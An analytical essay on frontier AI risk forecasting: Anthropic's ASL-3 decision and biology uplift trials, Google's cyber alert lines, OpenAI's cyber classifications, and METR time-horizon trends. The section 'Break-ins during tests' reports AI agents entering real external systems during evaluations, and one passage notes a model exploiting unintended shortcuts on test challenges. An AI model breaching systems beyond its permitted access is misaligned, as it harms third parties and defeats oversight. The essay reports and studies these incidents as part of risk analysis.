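These decisions only partly confirm the forecast, because Anthropic would probably have switched on ASL-3 for any strong successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After launching that model, it had decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready early and learn from using them, which was a sensible use of the warning. For example, it paid outside hackers to attack its new filters while they were guarding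 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not need them.

The tests of Claude Opus 4 gave mixed results. Anthropic had set a line for most of them:

| Test | Preset line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out ASL-3, above 80% indicates it | 83% and 72%, with five tries |
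| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the line |
| Knowledge of biological weapons | At least expert level on 27 of 33 questions | Better than experts on 17 |
| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | A working design that evades several screening methods | Not reached |

In the uplift trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write their plans, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. Every plan still contained at least one critical failure.

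The ratio of 2.53 was below the threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out ASL-3. The small size of the trial supports that judgment. Anthropic reported both averages as plus or minus 13 points. If those are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If they are standard errors, it runs from 0.8 to 7.6. Both ranges include 2.8. The two published ratios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2.1 and 1.5, also differ by much more than 2.53 and 2.8 do.

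Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 1.53 on Deloitte's updated grading. If the ratio kept growing at the pace between these two models, it would pass 2.8 in less than three weeks. Two noisy points are a poor basis for a trend, but they suggest that the ratio could cross the remaining margin in much less time than passes between releases.

No model could have reached the line at 5 times in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much. Anthropic's alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it meant a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups. The trial was therefore much better suited to clearing a model than to showing that one was dangerous.

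Even so, Anthropic had more direct evidence than its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited it with the only human uplift trial among seven AI companies in July 2025. OpenAI was still investing in laboratory studies with novices when it made its June forecast.

### "Cannot rule out" as a trigger

Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, and rule-in tests, which can show that it has crossed one. Most are rule-out tests, because showing a crossing usually requires trials with people, which are harder to run. Anthropic's policy required it to apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could not show that the model was below the threshold.

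Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described the model as "close enough that we can't rule it out", according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, but did not claim to know that it was dangerous. Under the earlier cost formula, taking precautions on that basis means acting at a low probability of danger and accepting many false alarms, so one false alarm would not show that the rule was wrong.

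The trigger works less well as tests become too easy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored above the expert average on the virology questions with images, so developers could no longer use that test to clear any model that scored at least as well. If developers don't replace such tests with harder ones, every new model will eventually set off the trigger, however harmless it is, and the trigger will give no information about how far a model is from the threshold.

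Anthropic reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further study showed the model didn't need them. But it also observed that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it. A temporary precaution can therefore easily last until the next, stronger model makes the question irrelevant.

Ho and Berg (2025) questioned tests of this kind in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Anthropic itself was unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with knowledge, and had funded longer studies to find out.

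### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who could attend 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

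The models included Claude Opus 4 and o3, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off. Participants worked alone on five harmless tasks resembling steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

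| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74–2.62) |

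The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but with only nine successes across both groups, the difference means little. The last row comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues chose after the trial to combine the tasks. It gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least somewhat. People with AI also got further through the procedures. A larger share of them succeeded at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

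The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants who used AI more heavily were not significantly more successful at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. The AI group's belief that AI was helping declined between the second and eighth weeks, while participants without access became more convinced that it would have helped.

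Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

### False alarm or working margin

There is a good case that the alarm was false, or at least early. Participants with access to the model for which Anthropic activated ASL-3, without its biological filters, were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those without access. The upper end of both intervals for the ratio is 2.62, just below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable. If Anthropic had applied that limit to this trial instead of to written plans, it could have cleared the models. The filters added in response to the alarm also used more computing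 power and sometimes blocked legitimate work.

If the two companies raised their original alarms early, other developers who follow METR's template will also raise theirs early, because the template uses these models' biology scores as its reference point.

The trial is much weaker evidence that the models were safe. Suppose a company had thought there was a 20% chance that AI tripled a novice's odds of success, and otherwise expected no effect. Given the trial's chance of detecting a tripling, a statistically insignificant result would lower that probability to about 7%. If the company had instead assigned the 20% to a doubling, the probability would fall only to about 14%. These calculations use only the lack of significance, and the estimate of 0.79 is stronger evidence against a large effect, but a company that acts at a 5% probability could reasonably have kept its safeguards.

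Hong and colleagues also tested less than the thresholds cover. Their trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps into a complete project. Participants could not study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help, whereas Anthropic's threshold includes groups. A determined attacker could spend far longer than the 156 hours participants had. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

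AI's help with planning could matter even if it gave no help in the laboratory. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has to succeed at planning and then at laboratory work, and that AI raises the chance of a sound plan from 25% to 63%. If the chance of succeeding in the laboratory is 6% either way, the overall chance rises from 1.5% to 3.8%, which is still a ratio of about 2.5. But the 25% and 63% are scores on a grading scheme, not probabilities, and every plan in Anthropic's trial had a critical failure, so the true chances could be far lower.

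The timing is another reason for the precaution. The results appeared in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. At the ninefold yearly growth used earlier, effective compute increases about fivefold in that time. A company that waited for this evidence would have released several stronger models without the safeguards, and the evidence would have covered only models it had already replaced.

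The margin seems to have worked, although it was probably wide. Both companies said openly that they had not established that their models had crossed the threshold, and the trial gives little reason to think that they had. The margin's width depends on how much extra help would make a novice dangerous, which neither the written tests nor the laboratory trial settles. Scores on biology questions overstated how much practical help the models gave, so a forecast based on those scores alone would have put the crossing too early.

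Waiting also risked irreversible harm, whereas the precaution could be relaxed later. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, called OpenAI's classification a "significant step". It noted OpenAI's finding that turning a model's help into a weapon would probably take repeated questions over a long period. This gives a company a chance to notice the attempt, provided its monitoring is already running.

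### How the companies classed later models

For Claude Opus 4.1, released in the summer of 2025, Anthropic ran biology tests intended to rule out ASL-4, the next threshold, along with some additional ASL-3 tests.

By 2026 Anthropic distinguished a lower threshold for known chemical and biological weapons from a higher one for novel weapons. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to the model's system card (September 2026). In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden large improvement.

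In 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 was near ASL-4 using questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms. SecureBio, which wrote the questions, expected human experts to score about 10%. Claude Opus 4 averaged 45%, up from 41% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic took the small improvement as weak evidence that the model was not much more capable, but it could not say what score would indicate danger. It also warned that a model could cross an important threshold unnoticed if its gains were gradual. Anthropic's other evidence was stronger. For example, an expert found that the model gave specialists little additional help, and the model mostly fell short on computational tasks.

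Outside testers of OpenAI's later models have also become more concerned about models helping experts. After testing successors to GPT-5.4, SecureBio called their potential to help expert actors with sophisticated planning a critical biosecurity consideration. It had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get around the safeguards.

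## Google's cyber alert level and what followed

OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology warnings described what each company expected of its next models. Google DeepMind relies more on alert lines set below its thresholds. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert line for cyberattacks, and three later models did too. Google judged that none of the four had reached the threshold itself.

### How Google places an alert line

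Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When it announced its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2024) defined such a level as the minimum ability a model needs to play a role in causing severe harm. The company uses "early warning evaluations" to check how close its models are to these levels. It sets an alert line low enough that a model below it is unlikely to reach the critical level before the next regular tests.

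The size of the gap therefore depends on how often Google tests. Under its first framework, it aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. In the accompanying technical report, Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Sixfold growth takes almost ten months at the rate used earlier, so the compute rule alone would require a wide gap.

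This gap allows for capability growth between tests but not for the time needed to build safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, if a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold, or add other measures such as more precise tests. Google could therefore easily avoid a pause by running more tests, which would be far less disruptive.

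Google set its alert threshold for automated AI research above the human score on a set of research tasks, because short, self-contained tasks like these suit AI. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions and did not trigger the alert.

### The alert of June 2025

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which took effect in February, had two critical levels for cyberattacks. A model reached the uplift level if it could cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold compared with the AI tools of 2024. It reached the autonomy level if it could drastically reduce the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations, for example by automating them.

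Google tested for both with hacking exercises in which a model has to retrieve hidden information from a simulated server. The older exercises had stopped being informative, because the easier ones were nearly all solved and the hardest were still out of reach. Google therefore added a "key skills" benchmark of 48 challenges based on real attacks. It covers finding information about a target, building tools, using them and avoiding detection. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report dated 17 June, gives these results for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

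| Exercises | Easy (college student) | Medium (graduate student) | Hard (experienced professional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older suite | 74 of 76 | 11 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Key skills | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 6 of 12 |

The second row shows that the model crossed the alert line for uplift. Google thought a revision of the model might reach the critical level in the next few months. It promised to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. The framework also allowed Google to hold back a release if the available safeguards were inadequate, but it chose the milder responses.

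Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each key-skills challenge and other models 10 to 30. If a model succeeds on 3% of its attempts, it has a 26% chance of solving the challenge within 10 attempts and a 78% chance within 50. Some of the improvement over earlier models may have come from the extra attempts. Counting rare successes is reasonable, since attackers can also try again, but a trend across models is reliable only if each model gets the same number of attempts.

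The report does not give the score that sets off the cyber alert, so outsiders could not check how much room was left. The definition of the critical level gives a rough idea. If a model removes a share s of an attack's cost, the cost falls by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s), so a tenfold cut means removing 90%. As a crude illustration, if solving half of the hard challenges removed half of the cost, the cost would fall only twofold. But the factor rises steeply as s approaches 1. Removing 80% of the cost gives a fivefold cut, and removing another 10 percentage points gives a tenfold one.

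Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released the first version of the model in late March without its safety report, and that critics called this a breach of the company's public commitments. An alert line gives the public no advance warning if the company publishes the result only after people have started using the model.

### From Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose model card is dated 1 August 2025, also passed the alert level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) credits Gemini 3 Pro with solving 11 of the 12 hard challenges. In two of the 11, the model found an unintended shortcut, but Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

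On the crude assumption above, solving 11 of the 12 challenges would mean a twelvefold cut in cost, which is past the original critical level. This almost certainly overstates the danger, because the challenges test isolated steps and one success in as many as 200 attempts was enough to pass. Google had expected the challenges to become too easy and had ordered 13 harder ones, which simulate whole multi-stage attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of these, so Google concluded that the model was below the critical level.

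The new challenges are better evidence about real attacks, but a score of zero provides little information about how far a model is from the threshold. Suppose an attack has four stages and a model succeeds at each 20% of the time. It completes the whole attack in 0.16% of attempts, and has an 8% chance of doing so at least once in 50 attempts. If its success rate at each stage doubles to 40%, that chance rises to 73%. One good new model could therefore solve most of the challenges even if its predecessor solved almost none. In November 2025, Google had one set of tests that was nearly saturated and another on which the model had not yet scored.

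The critical level had also changed between the two reports. In September 2025, Flynn, King and Dragan announced sharper definitions aimed at the most serious threats in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. A model now reaches the cyber level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The definition no longer includes the tenfold cut in cost, and the November report no longer lists the autonomy level. Expected harm is closer to what people care about, but it is harder to check than a cost ratio.

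The same revision appears to have switched off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Deep Think had passed the alert line, and for a time Google could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the alert under the new framework, although it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about as well on another. Google says the new framework is better calibrated to real-world harm, which may be right, but outsiders can no longer compare the two models' alert results.

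In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro became the fourth model to reach Google's cyber alert level. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' documents, quotes Google's finding that the model had stronger cyber abilities than Gemini 3 Pro but fell short of the critical level. Google's response was to "continue to deploy mitigations", almost the same wording as in November.

Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) made it explicit that the response to an alert may include moving the alert line, provided the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. It also introduced lower "tracked" levels to identify less extreme risks sooner, but none for cyberattacks.

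Google treated Gemini 4 Argon more cautiously. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced it on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that it went first to selected trusted defenders. Google told him that the model had already found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. The company's October safety report covers this access programme, monitoring after launch, and tests of whether attackers can get around the safeguards. Restricting the release is a much stronger precaution than the ones Google announced in June 2025, but it does not show that the model has reached the critical level.

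### OpenAI's two months' notice

OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers models that remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in this domain. The warning came about two months before the release, less than half of the 142 days between OpenAI's first biology warning and the release of ChatGPT agent.

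OpenAI was already working on several kinds of safeguards, because attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge and no single measure, such as restricting access to vetted users, would be enough. The notice was therefore useful mainly to outsiders, who learned from it that the next few releases might be different.

OpenAI's classification came in the same month that Google judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below its own critical level. The companies assessed different models against different thresholds, so neither result can be used to check the other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that a common threshold is hard to set because an ability that is advanced today may be routine defensive practice later, and because new vulnerabilities keep appearing while developers fix old ones. Later in 2026, less than a year after its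 earlier classification, OpenAI could not rule out that a model had reached Critical, the higher of its two cyber thresholds.

### Break-ins during tests

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR described the incident in an August investigation. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had done something similar, and The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had got into three companies' systems.

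These incidents show that by mid-2026 models from several developers could get into at least some real systems without a person directing each step. They don't establish that any model had reached Google's critical level, which depends on severe harm. They are more relevant to the autonomy level that Google had dropped, because that level concerned attacks on poorly defended organisations.

Counting from the June 2025 report gives a rough idea of how much time the first alert provided:

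| Event | Date | Months after Google's alert |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro tested, below the critical level | November 2025 | 5 |
| OpenAI's notice about High | December 2025 | 6 |
| OpenAI treats a model as High; Gemini 3.1 Pro below Google's critical level | February 2026 | 8 |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | 13 |
| Google gives Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first | September 2026 | 15 |

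By Google's own judgment, its alert came at least eight months before any crossing of the threshold. The alert came about thirteen months before the first of these break-ins, and OpenAI's notice came seven months before it. Either interval would have been long enough to check that test environments were sealed off from the internet.

A timely warning about an ability can still lead to the wrong precautions. The companies had mostly prepared for people misusing their models. Google's alert concerned such misuse, so its response centred on filters, monitoring and protecting the weights. Even under the 2026 framework, Google does not require the misuse safeguards needed for a release to be in place for internal use or further development. But the break-ins happened during testing, where such filters do little, and in Anthropic's cases the models were pursuing the tasks they had been given.

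### Open-weight models

Safeguards on a company's own service also lose much of their value once someone publishes a model of similar ability. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that this takes six to seven months, or about one and a half doublings at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks. A company that restricts a dangerous model therefore gives defenders roughly half a year to fix the vulnerabilities the model can find, unless the developers of open models hold back too.

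According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce the model's hacking ability by removing material on cyberattacks from its training. Its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Without the filtering, the odds of success would have doubled a little over four times relative to the predecessor; the filtering reversed just over one of those doublings. Moonshot published the weights in November.

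When Google decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may also take into account that other public models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding one model achieves little if attackers can use another. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

### An alert that stays on

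The first alert was a reasonable success. It identified a real and rapid improvement when nobody considered Google's models a serious hacking threat, and led Google to commission harder tests before it needed them. The Frontier Model Forum has since argued, in testimony on AI security, that the cyber abilities of today's models follow a long-standing trend and were not an unexpected jump. The Forum represents the industry, but independent data are consistent with its claim. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%, a roughly ninefold increase in the odds.

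Four models passed the alert level, and in Google's view none reached the critical level. Counting these as four false alarms would be misleading. After one model passes a fixed level, almost every stronger successor will too, so the later alerts repeated the first. Google had also said only that a model might reach the critical level in the following months, and the immediate effect of alerting early was some extra testing.

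The alerts had less effect over time. The first led to a response plan with new commitments, but the alerts for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro led Google to continue what it was already doing. Public benchmarks also became less useful. Axios quotes Slater, whose company attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, as saying the benchmarks were "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025.

Raising the alert threshold is therefore defensible, and probably necessary, if the new threshold is still low enough to leave time for a response. But a company under pressure to release a model may find it easier to raise the threshold than to act on an alert. Google could guard against this by publishing the old and new thresholds together, with the scores that triggered them. In its tests of multi-stage attacks, it could also base the next alert on how many stages a model completes, since that number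 would rise well before a model finished a whole attack.

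## Extrapolating METR's time horizons

Google's hacking exercises measured models poorly because a model tended to solve nearly all of a set or almost none of it. METR avoids this by using tasks that take people between a second and more than 20 hours, so most models pass some and fail others. From the results it calculates a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and plots it against the model's release date. Many forecasters rely on the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid progress, called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. METR published the trend in March 2025, so forecasters can now check it against twenty months of results.

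### From timed tasks to a doubling time

Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people with about five years of experience on average do the tasks as fast as they can. METR uses the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts as the task's length. For tasks without a reliable time, it uses estimates by experts or times from its own quality checks.

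Each model then attempts every task several times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is 50%. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds on 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks, and its horizon at 80% success is about 1.2 hours.

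In the last step, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the best models' time horizons against their release dates. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of very uneven difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

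### Measurements from March 2025 to November 2026

In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Models released later in 2025 matched or somewhat exceeded that trend.

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the measurement, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

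| Model | Released | Horizon on the original tasks | Horizon on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 hours |

On the new tasks, older models scored lower than before and recent models scored higher, so the trend got steeper. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and for models since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period it stayed at 196 days (which METR rounds up to seven months), partly because the three oldest models kept their original scores. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement but probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A developer using the post-2023 trend would have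 seen its forecast doubling time shorten by a fifth without any new model appearing.

Claude Opus 4.6 arrived a few weeks later and more than doubled the record. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

New, harder tasks followed in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

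The 27-hour horizon doesn't fit neatly onto the earlier series. Going from 5.3 hours to 27 in a year takes 2.3 doublings, or one every five months. But if horizons doubled every 3.6 months over that year, a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 implies 2.7 hours a year earlier, half of what version 1.1 gave for Claude Opus 4.5. So the new tasks probably produce shorter horizons for the same model. On the old scale, the same growth would have led to about 54 hours.

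### How the extrapolations did

Anyone can extend the published doubling times to November 2026 with the formula for the time to a threshold:

| Starting point | Doubling time | Models behind the doubling time | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, March 2025 | 7 months | Since 2019 | 7 hours |
| 1 hour, March 2025 | 4 months | Since 2024 | 32 hours |
| 2.3 hours, August 2025 | 135 days | 2025 only | 25 hours |
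| 5.3 hours, November 2025 | 196 days | Since 2019 | 19 hours |
| 5.3 hours, November 2025 | 131 days | Since 2023 | 37 hours |
| 5.3 hours, November 2025 | 89 days | Since 2024 | About 90 hours |

The headline trend of March 2025 was too slow. The 27-hour time horizon was nearly four times what the trend predicted, and the trend would not have reached that level until December 2027, thirteen months late. The old scale might have shown 54 hours, more than seven times the prediction.

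A fit to recent models alone would have done much better, at least in 2025. The second row is less impressive than it looks, because it is the middle of a wide range. It was based on only six models, which were consistent with a doubling time of anywhere from three months, which gives 102 hours, to five months, which gives 16 hours. Few people would have bet on the faster recent trend with so little data, when the slower long-run trend was based on six years of it.

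The 135 days in the third row come from ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached just over two hours. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. Extending that faster rate for another fifteen months gives a result very close to the November figure. By January 2026, the fit to models since 2024 had become the most aggressive of all, and it overshot on both scales. Recent data therefore helped, but the more recent fit was not always better.

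The best-documented forecast by a person is Ajeya Cotra's. On 14 January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised her estimate in case the recent acceleration was real.

Seven weeks later Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called that forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and in at least some attempts it had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. She now guessed that horizons on this sort of task would pass 100 hours by December, if they could still be measured.

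So far her first forecast looks better than the correction. The 27 hours are close to her January median. The first forecast does less well on the old scale, where 54 hours is above her 80th percentile, but another six weeks at the November rate would still bring the horizon to only about 70 hours by the end of the year. Her revision relied partly on one noisy measurement. If horizons double every seven months, as they did under the old trend, a 12-hour horizon in February grows to about 36 hours in December. Starting from 7 hours, which METR also got for February from a reasonable version of the analysis, gives 21 hours.

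Cotra also had a reason to expect growth to speed up further. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a year-long software project mostly consists of shorter pieces. An agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of almost any size by splitting them up, and its time horizon would rise sharply. She doubted this would fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. Long forecasts depend heavily on whether growth speeds up. METR notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing how much easier each further doubling gets can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

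### How uncertain a single horizon is

Version 1.1 estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an upper confidence bound 2.3 times as high. That gap is 1.2 doublings, or eight months of progress at the old rate and about four at the new one. With the original tasks, the upper bound had been 4.4 times the estimate. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings, or more than two years of progress at the old rate.

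The upper bounds are so high because the strongest models fail few of the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) makes a series of reasonable changes to the analysis to show how this affects the 12-hour horizon reported for Claude Opus 4.6. Excluding publicly available tasks cuts the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from a handful of public research-engineering tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and METR believes the scores are legitimate, so the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

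Strong models occasionally fail tasks that take a person only a few minutes, and these failures can lengthen their estimated time horizons. The failures make the fitted logistic curve slope more gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR tested this by counting the model as passing every task under 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's results, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

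The task lengths are also uncertain. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR found that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of single timed attempts within a factor of three. With errors this large, the tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

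These errors affect the trend less than they affect the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope, but it still shifts the forecast date.

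The slope may be wrong if the error grows with task length. This could happen if METR assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check, or if its estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low. The same proportional increase in human time may also add different amounts of difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may come from measuring difficulty in human time. This can't explain the growth since then, because Fithian found that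 above 30 minutes the relation between human time and difficulty is close to what METR assumes.

### Tests that run out of difficulty

METR knew early that models could outgrow its tasks. Most of the tasks were ones that models could not yet do but might manage in a year or two, and models became able to do them faster than METR could write replacements. By February 2026, even the tasks in version 1.1 of the suite, released only weeks before, were nearly exhausted, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

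Longer tasks are expensive mainly because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. This cost is proportional to task length, so if time horizons double every 3.6 months, the cost of timing people on tasks that long does too. At that rate, if METR built a set with plenty of tasks up to four times the current best horizon, models would reach the top of it in about seven months.

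When models can complete most of a test's tasks, the test becomes less useful to a developer watching a threshold. The central estimate still looks precise enough to plot, but the upper bound, which matters more for safety, exceeds what the test can measure.

### What a horizon in hours warns of

None of the large developers defines a capability threshold in hours, though Anthropic's former checkpoint, at software tasks of two to eight hours, came close. The March 2025 trend implied a two-hour horizon in October 2025 and an eight-hour horizon in December 2026. METR measured a horizon above two hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and above eight hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The trend's dates were therefore two months too late for a crossing forecast seven months ahead, and ten months too late for one forecast 21 months ahead. This makes the trend useful for setting an alert line,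 provided the developer leaves a margin of about half the forecast lead time.

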